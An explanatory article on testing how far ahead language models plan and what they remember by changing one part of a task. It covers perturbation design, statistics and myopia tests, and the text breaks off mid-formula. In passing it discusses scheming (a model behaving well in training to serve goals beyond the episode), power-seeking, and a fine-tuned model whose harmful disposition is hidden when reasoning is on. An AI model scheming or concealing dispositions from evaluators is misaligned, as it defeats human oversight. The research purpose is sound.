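# Testing How Far Ahead AI Systems Plan and What They Remember by Controlled Perturbation

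## Planning horizon, memory and the logic of a perturbation experiment

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, and most AI systems in wide use today are built around one. We cannot tell just by reading the output how far ahead such a system plans or how much of what came before it retains. For example, a model could write the same couplet whether it chose the rhyme before beginning the second line or found a word that happened to fit when it reached the end.

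In a perturbation experiment, the experimenter changes one part of a task, of its history or of the system's own earlier output, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the system's present behaviour changes. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for finding out whether a system plans. A system that cannot plan may be unable to solve long problems, and one that plans without writing its plan down could pursue goals that nobody intended.

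### From text to action

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text in its context window, which is everything it can read at that moment. Software then picks one token, and a setting called temperature controls how. Above zero, the software picks at random, favoring more probable tokens, while at zero it always picks the most likely one, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it. The software adds the token to the end of the text, and the model repeats the process on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred repetitions.

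The procedure has no separate place for a plan, and the first and longest stage of training scores the model only on the next token. This need not make language models short-sighted, although *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) remarks that it would seem to. Anyone choosing between "a" and "an" needs some idea of the word that follows, and a model that predicts the article well must do something similar. The model's activations, which are the intermediate results of its computation, can carry information about words that are not due for some time. Experiments are needed to find out how far ahead this information extends.

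Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text enters the context window, and the model processes it like any other text as it continues writing. A plan can therefore be written in the chain of thought or represented in the activations, or there may be no plan.

A model becomes an agent when software acts on the text it writes. This software, called the harness, gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as web search or a command line. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context window. This repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. Many harnesses also keep notes in a file, because a long job overflows the window. A test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks,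 is named for the gap between what a model can do in one step and what the system around it can reliably finish over many.

### Two distances, one definition

Suppose a model acts as dispatcher for a courier. At the depot it must choose a bicycle (option A) or a van (option B), and the courier then visits ten addresses in a fixed order and cannot switch vehicles. The brief describes each address. Two versions of the brief differ only in whether the street at the sixth address is open or closed to vans. If the model picks the bicycle more often when the street is closed, a condition six stops ahead has affected its choice at the depot.

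Write P₀(a) for the probability that the system takes action a in the original task, and Pₖ(a) for the probability in a version where only the consequence at distance k differs. A convenient measure of the effect is

D(k) = ½ Σₐ |P₀(a) − Pₖ(a)|

With two options, D(k) is the size of the change in the probability of choosing A. It is 0 when the perturbation has no effect and 1 when it switches the system from always choosing one option to always choosing the other. Repeated runs of an unchanged task also differ, and the size of that difference is the noise floor, ε. The planning horizon is the largest k for which D(k) exceeds ε.

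Memory span is defined in the same way as the planning horizon, but for past events. The experimenter changes an event k steps in the past, such as a customer's remark that she accepts parcels only with a signature, and compares what the system does now. The span is the largest k at which the effect exceeds the noise floor. It can be much shorter than the context window, which limits how far back the model can read, because old text within the window may no longer affect what the model does.

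The definition uses the largest k with an effect, rather than stopping at the first k without one, because effects need not shrink steadily with distance. A closed street at the last address may have a larger effect than one at the fourth because the end of a list stands out. However, this definition makes the horizon sensitive to false alarms. If an experimenter tests twenty distances at which the perturbation has no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%, and a single false alarm far out is enough to set the horizon. The experimenter therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second batch of runs for far distances.

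Other measures with similar names describe the length of the work, not how far ahead a system plans. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the horizon that a task requires from the horizon that a run realizes, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. An agent could get through all eighty by looking only one step ahead at each. The same paper describes a run of 98 agent actions over 22 minutes in which the agent made only two changes to the outside world: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The widely quoted "time horizon" of AI systems is also a length of work. It gives the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time.

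### Why the number needs three labels

Suppose a system looks ahead but halves the weight of a consequence for each step of delay, and its choice shifts detectably only when the weighted values of its options differ by at least one point. A change worth 10 points stays above that threshold for three steps (10 × 0.5³ = 1.25) and falls below it at the fourth. A change worth 100 points stays above it for six, so the same system on the same task has a horizon of three or six steps depending on the size of the change. In general, if each step of delay multiplies the weight by γ, the horizon for a change of size S and a threshold θ is the largest whole k for which S × γᵏ ≥ θ, so it grows with the logarithm of S.

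The task matters at least as much. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed language models' activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes from before an output shared with those from later positions, across synthetic grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary prose. The early activations held information about tokens beyond the next one when the task required looking further ahead, but the dependence was concentrated at nearby positions when local grammar determined the output. Their measure is a statistical association, which they use only to compare conditions within one setting, so it does not prove that the early information influences later output.

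Nainani and colleagues intervened inside Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and found that it switched between planning and improvising across similar programming tasks, and even between successive tokens of one answer. An average planning horizon for that model would not describe any of those tasks very well. To be usable, a horizon figure must be reported with the system, the task and the size of the perturbation.

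### What "myopia" can mean

Researchers use "myopia" for any disregard of later consequences, so the word covers quite different conditions. The dispatcher makes the same choice at the depot whether it fails to predict that a van will get stuck at the sixth address or predicts this but gives it no weight, perhaps because training rewarded only the speed of the first delivery.

*Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models*, by Evan Murphy and a co-author, defines myopia by the purpose of a model's computation. A myopic model chooses each token only to make that token accurate, while a non-myopic one can accept a worse score on the present token to get a better score over several tokens. Under this definition, a model that anticipates "orangutan" in order to predict "an" correctly is still myopic, because it uses the anticipated word only to improve the present token. One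 commenter on their post used the word for a model that represents nothing past the next token, and much of the argument there was about the difference between the two definitions.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) measures this difference. It separates pre-caching, in which a model does work at one position to help with later ones, from "breadcrumbs", which are by-products of the present prediction that happen to help later. The study compared ordinary transformers (the network design behind most current language models) with transformers trained myopically, and used the gap in performance as a measure of pre-caching. It found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones.

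Myopic systems also differ in how far ahead they look. A system can consider only the next token, only the next action, or only what happens before the end of the episode, which is the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit, such as one game or one conversation. An agent can plan well across a whole episode and be indifferent to the next one. This boundary matters for concerns about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to serve goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith points out in *Two concepts of an "episode"* that the boundary is ambiguous, because the period over which training actually pushes a model to optimize may differ from the unit that people would naturally call an episode.

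*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) offers one test of whether a system takes later periods into account. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* describes it as a prisoner's dilemma that the system plays against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers the reward now and raises it at the next time step, so a system that ignores the next step should defect. The 2020 study also rotated learners through different environments, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from investing in later reward. This context swapping suppressed investing in the simple tests but not in a simulated content recommender.

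Suppose that closing the street at the sixth address changes nothing in the dispatcher's choices. The model may not have traced the route that far, or it may have traced it and discounted the delay. If the sixth delivery falls on the next day's shift, the model may consider only the present shift. It may also have planned correctly and found that the closure didn't matter because the driver could use a car park on the corner. All four explanations fit the null result, so the experimenter needs further perturbations to distinguish them. Raising the penalty tests for discounting, since a large enough penalty should change the choices of a system that discounts but not those of a system that never traced the route. Placing the same delay just inside and just outside the shift tests for an episode boundary. The experimenter can also ask the model what will happen at the sixth address. A correct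 answer shows that the model can compute the consequence, but not that it would have done so unasked.

### Where a system can keep a fact

Memory tests run into a parallel difficulty, because an agent can hold the same fact in more than one place.

The customer's remark about signatures may be in the context window, as part of the transcript, or in external notes that the harness stores and feeds back in when needed. The experimenter can edit either one directly without changing the other. A fact may also be stored in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. For example, a model may have learned in training that central Venice has no roads, regardless of what the brief says about vans. Editing weights is awkward, so experimenters use invented towns and customers that no training text could have covered.

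Another kind of memory is internal state that the model never writes down. If a user tells a model to pick a number and keep it secret, no text records the number, so an experimenter has nothing to edit. Keeping such a value fixed across turns is called latent state persistence, and the experimenter has to infer it from how consistent the model's later answers are with each other.

Duplicates can spoil a memory test. If a remark appears in both the transcript and the agent's notes, deleting either copy alone may not change the agent's behavior, and an experimenter who never deletes both together will wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither.

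### The parts of the experiment

A perturbation experiment starts with rival hypotheses that make different predictions. Nainani and colleagues test planning against improvisation. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", a model that plans settles early on "rabbit" or "habit" and builds the second line towards it, while one that improvises writes word by word and looks for a rhyme at the end. Suppressing the rhyme word inside the model early in the second line should therefore change the words leading up to the rhyme if the model plans, and leave them unchanged if it improvises. They label a case "can't say" if the target word was already in the prompt or the intervention reduced the output to nonsense. Without such a category, an experiment has to count doubtful cases as planning or improvisation.

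For the dispatcher, four hypotheses and three changes give the following predictions for how often it chooses the bicycle.

| Hypothesis | Closed street at the sixth address | Closed street off the route | Closed street at the first address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works through the whole route | more often | no change | more often |
| Reacts to the words "closed to vans" anywhere | more often | more often | more often |
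| Looks only at the next stop | no change | no change | more often |
| Follows habit and ignores the brief | no change | no change | no change |

We need all three columns to distinguish a system that plans ahead from one that merely reacts to a phrase, because either could respond to the closed street at the sixth address.

Each column needs a matched pair, two versions of the brief that differ in only one place. Length, tone and the order of the options have to stay the same, because a change in any of them may shift the choice by itself.

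The closed street off the route is a negative control, a change of the same kind and size that should not affect a system that plans. Work at the UK AI Security Institute applies similar reasoning on a larger scale. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, measured how 12 features of the environment, six strategic and six non-strategic, affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 language models. Without the non-strategic features, the study could not have distinguished a model that responds to strategic considerations from one that responds to any change.

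The closed street at the first address is a positive control. If it doesn't change the model's choice, the test is broken or the model is not reading the brief, and a null result at the sixth address is uninformative. A graded control is better still. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained models on medical advice with a known share of subtly harmful answers, from none to all, to find out how small a shift in a model's behavioural tendencies his questions could detect. He could then state the test's sensitivity in terms of that share.

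The experimenter then repeats the test at a series of distances, moving the closed street from the first address to the tenth. If the brief lists the addresses in delivery order, later deliveries also appear further down the page, so the effect of distance in time is mixed with that of position in the text. Listing the addresses in random order, each with its delivery number, separates these effects.

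Finally, the experiment requires repeated runs, including runs in which nothing has changed, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero on a large open model. The runs produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common completion appeared only 78 times, so two runs of the same prompt would match less than 8% of the time.

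Outputs differ because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. The order can change the last digit of the result, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When Thinking Machines replaced the routines with versions that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of processors also affect the output, and that in reasoning models a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, accuracy in earlier work varied by a few points between runs at nominally fixed settings.

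Temperature zero can also hide or exaggerate changes in preference. A dispatcher that favours the bicycle by 51% to 49% will then pick it nearly every time, so a rise from 51% to 90% goes undetected, while a rise from 49% to 51% looks like a complete reversal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the experimenter wants to study behaviour at the lower temperature.

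### Fifty against sixty-two

Suppose the dispatcher chooses the bicycle in 50 of 100 runs with the street open and in 62 of 100 with it closed. The difference is 0.12. For two independent sets of runs, its standard error is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √(0.25/100 + 0.2356/100) ≈ 0.070

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.12 ± 0.14. It runs from about −0.02 to 0.26 and includes zero. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same two rates, the standard error falls to 0.022 and the interval narrows to 0.12 ± 0.04, which excludes zero.

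If the true shift is 12 points, an experiment with 100 runs per version has only about a 41% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 265 runs per version. The required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a 3-point shift needs about 4,300 runs per version for the same 80% chance.

The noise floor also depends on how many runs a laboratory can afford. Two batches of 100 unchanged runs, with a true rate of 50%, will differ by 14 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. With batches of 1,000, that gap falls to about 4 points. Since the horizon is the largest distance whose effect clears this floor, a better-funded laboratory will tend to find a longer horizon in the same system. This is awkward for a definition, and a good reason to publish D(k) with its interval at every distance instead of the horizon alone.

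An experimenter who runs one brief 1,000 times also learns only about that brief. A claim about courier routes in general needs many briefs, and then the spread between briefs matters as well as the spread between runs. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third. Running it four times cuts the variance by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires new questions. Closely related questions add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On one reading test whose questions share passages, the standard error was about three times too small until Miller accounted for the grouping.

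Pairing reduces the number of samples needed. If every brief appears in both versions and the analysis uses the difference within each pair, anything that makes a brief favour bicycles equally in both versions cancels out. By Miller's formula for paired scores, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores halves the variance of the difference compared with uncorrelated scores. When the answer is a single token with no reasoning before it, the experimenter can read the probability of "A" directly instead of sampling.

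Published comparisons often leave all this out. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, re-analysed a public leaderboard of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### "No significant effect" and "no planning"

Medical statisticians have warned for decades against treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a reported calculation had called for 1,800. It had a 5% chance of detecting the difference its investigators considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed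 for a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), Altman and Bland discuss a study that declared an operation ineffective although its confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

The dispatcher with 100 runs per version has the same problem. Its interval includes both no effect and a shift of 26 points, so there are too few runs to conclude that "the model does not plan six steps ahead." A null result is informative when the interval is narrow. Rates of 50% and 50.5% over 1,000 runs each give an interval from about −4 to +5 points, so any shift in this task is probably under five points. Kaplan's method includes reporting, with each finding of "no change," the largest change that the data do not rule out.

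Even a tight null result applies only to the conditions tested. Default behaviour is what a system does under an ordinary prompt, while elicited capability is the best performance anyone obtains after serious attempts with better prompts, worked examples, tools or further training. A dispatcher that ignores the sixth address by default might consider it if prompted to check every stop first, and changes of wording have reversed conclusions in published tests. Success after elicitation shows that the system has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a better attempt might have worked.

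Kaplan's own results show that testing a model in only one setting can miss an effect, though they concern a model's dispositions and not its planning. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on the mixtures of good and harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, for training sets up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A test of only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have found no effect and led to a wrong conclusion about the model, even with sound statistics.

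## Changing what a model will have to write later

When a model only writes text, choosing one word makes some continuations possible and rules out others. An experimenter can change those continuations, much as closing a street changes the consequences of the courier dispatcher's choice. One design gives the model a next token with no meaning of its own, such as the letter A or B, and varies what has to follow it. The letter is neutral because a model could otherwise avoid an obscene sentence simply because its first word is rare in the training text, which takes no foresight.

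### Two letters and a toxic option

In 2022 Murphy and Megan Kinniment, who knew of no earlier public test for myopia in machine learning models, told language models to pick at random between two answers labelled A and B. One answer was a friendly offer of help. The other combined an obscene insult with several conspiracy theories. The experimenters looked only at the first token of the reply and compared the probabilities of the two letters:

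L = ln [P(toxic option's letter) / P(helpful option's letter)]

L is zero when the model follows the instruction and gives both letters the same chance. At L = −1, the helpful option's letter is about 2.7 times as likely as the other (73% versus 27%).

They averaged L over 1,088 test prompts that varied in wording, options and order. Another 1,122 control prompts offered two toxic answers or two helpful ones. For these, L compared the first letter with the second, which would reveal whether a model simply favoured the letter A.

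Murphy and Kinniment tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci) and the InstructGPT version of each, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They expected the two families to differ because the base models had learned only to predict the next token, whereas fine-tuning used judgements of whole answers and so might favour a model that could foresee where an answer was heading. The base models all averaged close to zero. The InstructGPT versions of Ada, Babbage and Davinci leaned clearly away from the toxic option's letter, while Curie's hardly differed from its base model. On the control prompts, all four InstructGPT averages were near zero but slightly negative, which Murphy and Kinniment could not explain.

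The evidence is weaker than a thousand prompts would suggest, because each set combined about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates. The authors advise readers to mentally widen the error bars. They had also thought these models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for whole answers that people like. OpenAI then clarified that most of them had learned by imitating human demonstrations and model-written samples that human labellers had given top marks. If few toxic samples got top marks, imitating the top-rated samples one token at a time would also teach a model to avoid openings that lead to toxic text.

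### Why the authors withdrew their first reading

Murphy and Kinniment later realised that the model did not have to be anticipating the text each letter stood for. They had first taken the result as a sign of non-myopia because the letters themselves were neutral. But the prompt prints both options next to their letters, so the model has already read the toxic text by the time it chooses. A model that never looks past the next token could still learn to avoid tokens that appear near unpleasant text, including a neutral letter. The perturbation changed what the model had already read as well as what it would have to write later. The control prompts cannot separate these two effects, because both letters in a control prompt appear beside similar text.

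The model also probably would not have had to write the toxic text, since "A" alone was a sufficient answer.

The proposed fix compares two kinds of prompt. In the first, the letter alone is enough, while the second implies that the model should go on to repeat the option. In the paper's example of the second kind, a coin toss decides which of two sentences the model is to say, and the prompt breaks off just before the result. Both kinds contain the toxic text, so its tone can affect the choice in both. Suppose L averages −0.4 when the letter is enough and −1.0 when the model would have to repeat the option. Tone could account for −0.4 in both cases, and the remaining −0.6 would be evidence that the model looks ahead. If L is −0.4 in both, the leaning is probably myopic.

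This comparison only works if the prompts match closely, and those in the published examples don't. In the coin example, the next word is "heads" or "tails" instead of a letter, and an instruction to say a sentence may draw more attention to its content than an instruction to choose one. Better-matched prompts would be identical until a final instruction to give either the letter alone or the letter followed by the full answer.

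Murphy and Kinniment wrote that they would post the results of the follow-up, but their post still lists it as "in progress", and they do not appear to have published any. The 2022 data show that three fine-tuned models were less likely to choose a letter printed beside toxic text, but do not establish whether any of them looked ahead.

### Tiger or orangutan

The discussion under the post produced another test, in which the later word doesn't have to appear in the prompt. English speakers choose "a" or "an" by the sound of the next word. A model without information about the coming noun could at best follow the overall frequencies, which the commenter Gwern put at roughly 95 to 5 in favour of "a".

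Gwern prompted GPT-3 to complete a sentence naming the animal in a zoo cage, which the prompt described as a fierce orange predator from India. GPT-3 was more likely to write "a", which fits "tiger", than "an". When Gwern forced "an", GPT-3 continued with "Indian tiger". A second prompt described a clever orange ape from Indonesia and should have produced "an orangutan", but GPT-3 gave "a" a probability of 55% and "an" 45%, and wrote "orangutan" after either. Gwern's explanation was that many published pages, including some from respected organisations, mistakenly write "a orangutan".

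The weakness is that the two descriptions differ in several words, any of which could affect the article. For instance, the orangutan prompt mentions an ape, and "ape" often follows "an" in ordinary text. A model could raise the probability of "an" because of that association, without having chosen an animal.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removed this confound by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the sound of the coming word. A model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers. In the embeddings of three small open models, Kim and Lee found a direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They fitted it on regular spellings such as "apple" and "banana" and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It sorted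 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions correctly in the three models.

They then made up 500 words by drawing random embeddings that resembled those of real words, so the models could not have memorised an article for any of them. They gave each word a series of versions that differed only along this direction. Each model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning that the speaker saw one of these things, and the English translation already began "I saw". The Chinese doesn't indicate which English article to use. As Kim and Lee moved a word from the consonant end to the vowel end, all three models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an", although the preference for "an" was weaker.

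One difficulty from the steering test remains, because the made-up word appears in the Chinese sentence and its sound could directly raise the probability of "an", whether or not the model expects to write the word next. Kim and Lee address this with measurements inside the model, which suggest that it predicts the coming word. A behavioural test could address it with a control like the closed street off the route, in which the made-up word appears elsewhere in the Chinese sentence and an ordinary noun follows the article.

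Kim and Lee also asked the models directly whether each made-up noun began with a vowel or a consonant sound. The change that had switched the articles barely affected the answers. An experimenter who relied only on this question would have missed a distinction that the models were using as they wrote.

### The article test at scale

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave the Qwen-3 family of open models descriptions of professions and objects without naming them. For example, a model should complete a description of someone who handles financial records with "an accountant". Of the 458 descriptions, 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately.

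Every model got "a" right in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (weights), always chose "a", so they failed on "an". Accuracy on "an" improved steadily through the middle sizes, and the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80%. The descriptions still differ in many words, as Gwern's did, but a chance association with one of those words matters less across several hundred items.

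A companion task comes closer to a matched pair. The model reads that there were five dogs and four left, and must continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". Changing "four" to "three" changes the correct verb but leaves the prompt almost the same. On the 360 items of this kind, all the models handled "are", but the two smallest failed on "is" and the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance. Models with 8 billion or more parameters scored perfectly. This task also weakens the objection that a model might store "an accountant" as a single unit and so need no plan, since a model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog" that way.

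The small models could do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, even the smallest model gave the right number, including after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". The models may do the subtraction only when they reach the number, or they may do it earlier but not use the result to choose the verb. Either way, the null result at the verb means that they didn't use the answer in time.

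Success also depended on the language. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is weaker outside English and Chinese.

An experimenter can also keep the question the same and push the model's activations towards a different noun. *What's the plan?* (2026) did this with pairs of nouns that take different articles, as part of a study of 23 models. Pushing a model towards a noun that starts with a vowel made "an" more frequent before the noun appeared, and pushing it the other way made "a" more frequent.

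### Whether this counts as non-myopia

Under Murphy's definition of myopia, the article results are not evidence against it, because GPT-3 loses no accuracy on the article by inferring the noun. Gwern interpreted the results as evidence against myopia.

Murphy and Kinniment sketch a test in which a model that looks ahead would accept a higher loss on the present token to reduce its loss on later ones. Suppose that in the training text the word "this" is followed 9,999 times by ordinary English and once by an odd string of symbols and then a long run of the letter "a". A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. The odd string has a loss of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, and the run of letters after it adds almost nothing. If ordinary prose has a loss of about 3 per token, four tokens of it add up to about 12. A model that minimised its total loss over four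 or more tokens of its own output would therefore choose the odd string, while one that considered only the next token almost never would. Murphy and Kinniment would be surprised if base GPT-3 failed this test, and they note that finding suitable strings in real training data would be laborious.

Another commenter doubted that the distinction is so clear. A model trained only on prediction already computes properties of the next token that amount to forecasts of later ones, and fine-tuning may just teach it to use these forecasts. Non-myopia would then describe how the system generalises more than it describes a new kind of computation.

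The planning horizon doesn't depend on the outcome of this argument, since it includes any effect of a later consequence on the present choice. If changing the noun changes the article, the model looks at least one word past the article. But the argument does affect what we can infer about safety. Murphy thinks a model that looks ahead only to predict the next token plausibly lacks the tendency to seek power or resources as a means to other ends, while a model that accepts a present loss for a future gain may develop it. An article test can't distinguish these two kinds of model, because the best article for the present token is also the best one for the sentence.

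### Sentences as destinations

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) set a more distant target than a noun one word away. It gave a model the opening of a children's story and a sentence that the story should reach, for instance four sentences later. GPT-4 then judged pairs of stories by two models. Often neither story reached its goal, and GPT-4 declared a draw.

Reaching the goal would not prove much about planning, however, because a model can paste in the required sentence without preparing for it. In one pair, the judge preferred the story that contained the sentence word for word. A perturbation test would give the same opening two different goals and compare the sentences in between. If those sentences differ from the start, the goal has affected the text four sentences before the goal sentence appears. Since the goal is in the prompt and may influence the story even without planning,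 the test would also need a control in which the same sentence appears in the prompt as part of some other story.

Rhyme has the same problem. In the couplet task that Nainani and colleagues use to separate planning from improvisation, a model can produce a good rhyme either way. Hanna and Ameisen found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 rhymed about 60% of its couplets, but when they intervened inside the model, they found little sign that it chose earlier words to set up the rhyme.

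### When the model's own words change the plan

The text a model has already written can change what it was going to write next. This complicates these tests, which assume that the model has one plan and that the experimenter can reveal it by changing the plan's target.

Hanna and Ameisen show this by choosing the earlier word for the model. After the correct article, the Qwen-3 models larger than 4 billion parameters produced the intended noun more than 80% of the time. After the wrong article, even the best did so only 30% to 40% of the time, and the result was ungrammatical. In the problems about dogs, the two largest models often gave an answer that fit the grammar but was arithmetically wrong. If the experimenter supplied "is" where several dogs remained, they tended to write "1".

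Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that something similar happens without any interference. They describe a plan as a whole response s and its probability, given a prompt I, by Bayes' rule:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

P(s) is the model's prior, the probability it gives each response before taking this prompt into account, and P(I | s) measures how well a response fits the prompt. People write most prompts, and their prose differs subtly from a model's own. Yan and colleagues propose that this difference makes the model's estimate of fit uncertain, so the prior dominates at first. As the model's own text accumulates, the uncertainty falls and the plan shifts towards responses that fit the prompt. An early plan would then predict later output poorly, even in a model that can plan.

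In the first experiment, two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, guessed the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row at temperature zero. The models did this with 69 different starting heights, and a regression predicted later guesses from each model's activations. The predictions got much worse the further ahead they reached. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

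This pattern is consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations. Lists written at temperature zero tend to become repetitive, which makes their next items easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6, whose activations would predict many future tokens even though the task needs no plan. The regression at each position also used more than 3,500 activation values to fit only 69 sequences, which makes a close fit easy to get.

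The second experiment is a real perturbation because it changes who wrote the earlier text. The experimenters gave each model 64 random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and asked it to continue the sequence with 64 more. They then started afresh, showed each model only its own 64 numbers, and asked for another continuation. They ran this 100 times for each of seven means. The table gives the average first number each model wrote.

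| True mean | Llama, after real samples | Llama, after its own | Qwen, after real samples | Qwen, after its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 | −14.3 | −13.0 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 | −29.5 | −29.1 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 | −50.9 | −50.4 |

After real samples, the models' first numbers were often too low, and the models corrected this in the following numbers, sometimes overshooting. Yan and colleagues say the prior drew the early numbers towards about −30. Llama's first number was on average 5.3 away from the true mean after real samples and 2.4 away after its own samples. For Qwen, the averages were 2.2 and 1.3.

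Llama improved significantly at three of the seven means and got significantly worse at two, 30 and −30. Qwen showed no significant difference between the two conditions at any mean. The authors point out that after self-written samples, fewer of the first numbers differed significantly from the true mean (four instead of six for Llama, two instead of four for Qwen). But Qwen's averages in that condition were also noisier at all seven means, which alone makes significant differences rarer. A steady pull towards −30 should also have caused the largest error at a true mean of 50, but Llama's error was largest at 10 and almost absent at 30.

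The design also doesn't establish that authorship matters. A model's own numbers may be more regular than random ones, and a regular list is easier to continue whoever wrote it. Giving Llama the numbers that Qwen wrote, and Qwen the numbers that Llama wrote, would separate the effect of familiarity from that of regularity. Yan and colleagues say they don't know whether free prose behaves like lists of numbers. If it does, a planning horizon measured at the first word of an answer will be too short for the rest of the answer, and experimenters will have to repeat the perturbation at several points in the output.

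## Moving rewards and routes in choice tasks

In prose, an experimenter can rarely change a later word without also changing something the model has already read. Choice tasks allow cleaner changes. If the system reaches a sum of money several moves after its first decision, the experimenter can move the money or reconnect the route without changing the first decision itself. A prompt that describes the task still includes the amounts, but changing one number alters the text much less than replacing a friendly sentence with an insult.

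### Rewards at one, two and three steps

Suppose a system chooses among three doors and then makes two more moves, collecting points at each step. Behind door C, it also has to turn left or right.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| C, then left | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| C, then right | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

A greedy planner compares only the first rewards and takes A. A two-step planner adds up the first two rewards on each path, finds 5 for A, 8 for B and at most 4 for C, and takes B. A full planner adds up all three rewards and takes C. Door A is a trap for the greedy planner because its first reward is the largest but its total is the smallest, and B is a trap for the two-step planner.

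One choice in one tree is weak evidence of planning, since a system that favours the letter C would make the same choice as a full planner. The experimenter therefore changes one reward at a time and observes the system's first choice each time.

| Version | Greedy | Two-step | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | C |
| A's first reward falls from 5 to 0 | B | B | C |
| B's second reward falls from 6 to 0 | A | A | C |
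| C's last reward falls from 10 to 0 | A | B | B |

Each planner responds to only one of the changes. The full planner counts B's second reward, but when that reward disappears, it stays with C because C was already better. An experimenter would be wrong to infer from this row that the system ignores the second step. A perturbation affects a planner's choice only if it changes which door the planner calculates to be best. Raising B's second reward from 6 to 11 would do this for the full planner, since B would then be worth 13.

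A delay can also make the task depend on memory. If the system sees a clue at the first door and needs it at the third step, it may fail because it forgot the clue or because it planned poorly. Telling these explanations apart requires a different design.

### What a short lookahead can cost

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, give a general form of these planners. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each action a in state s, their k-lookahead policy computes

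Q̃ₖ(s, a) = max [r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ]

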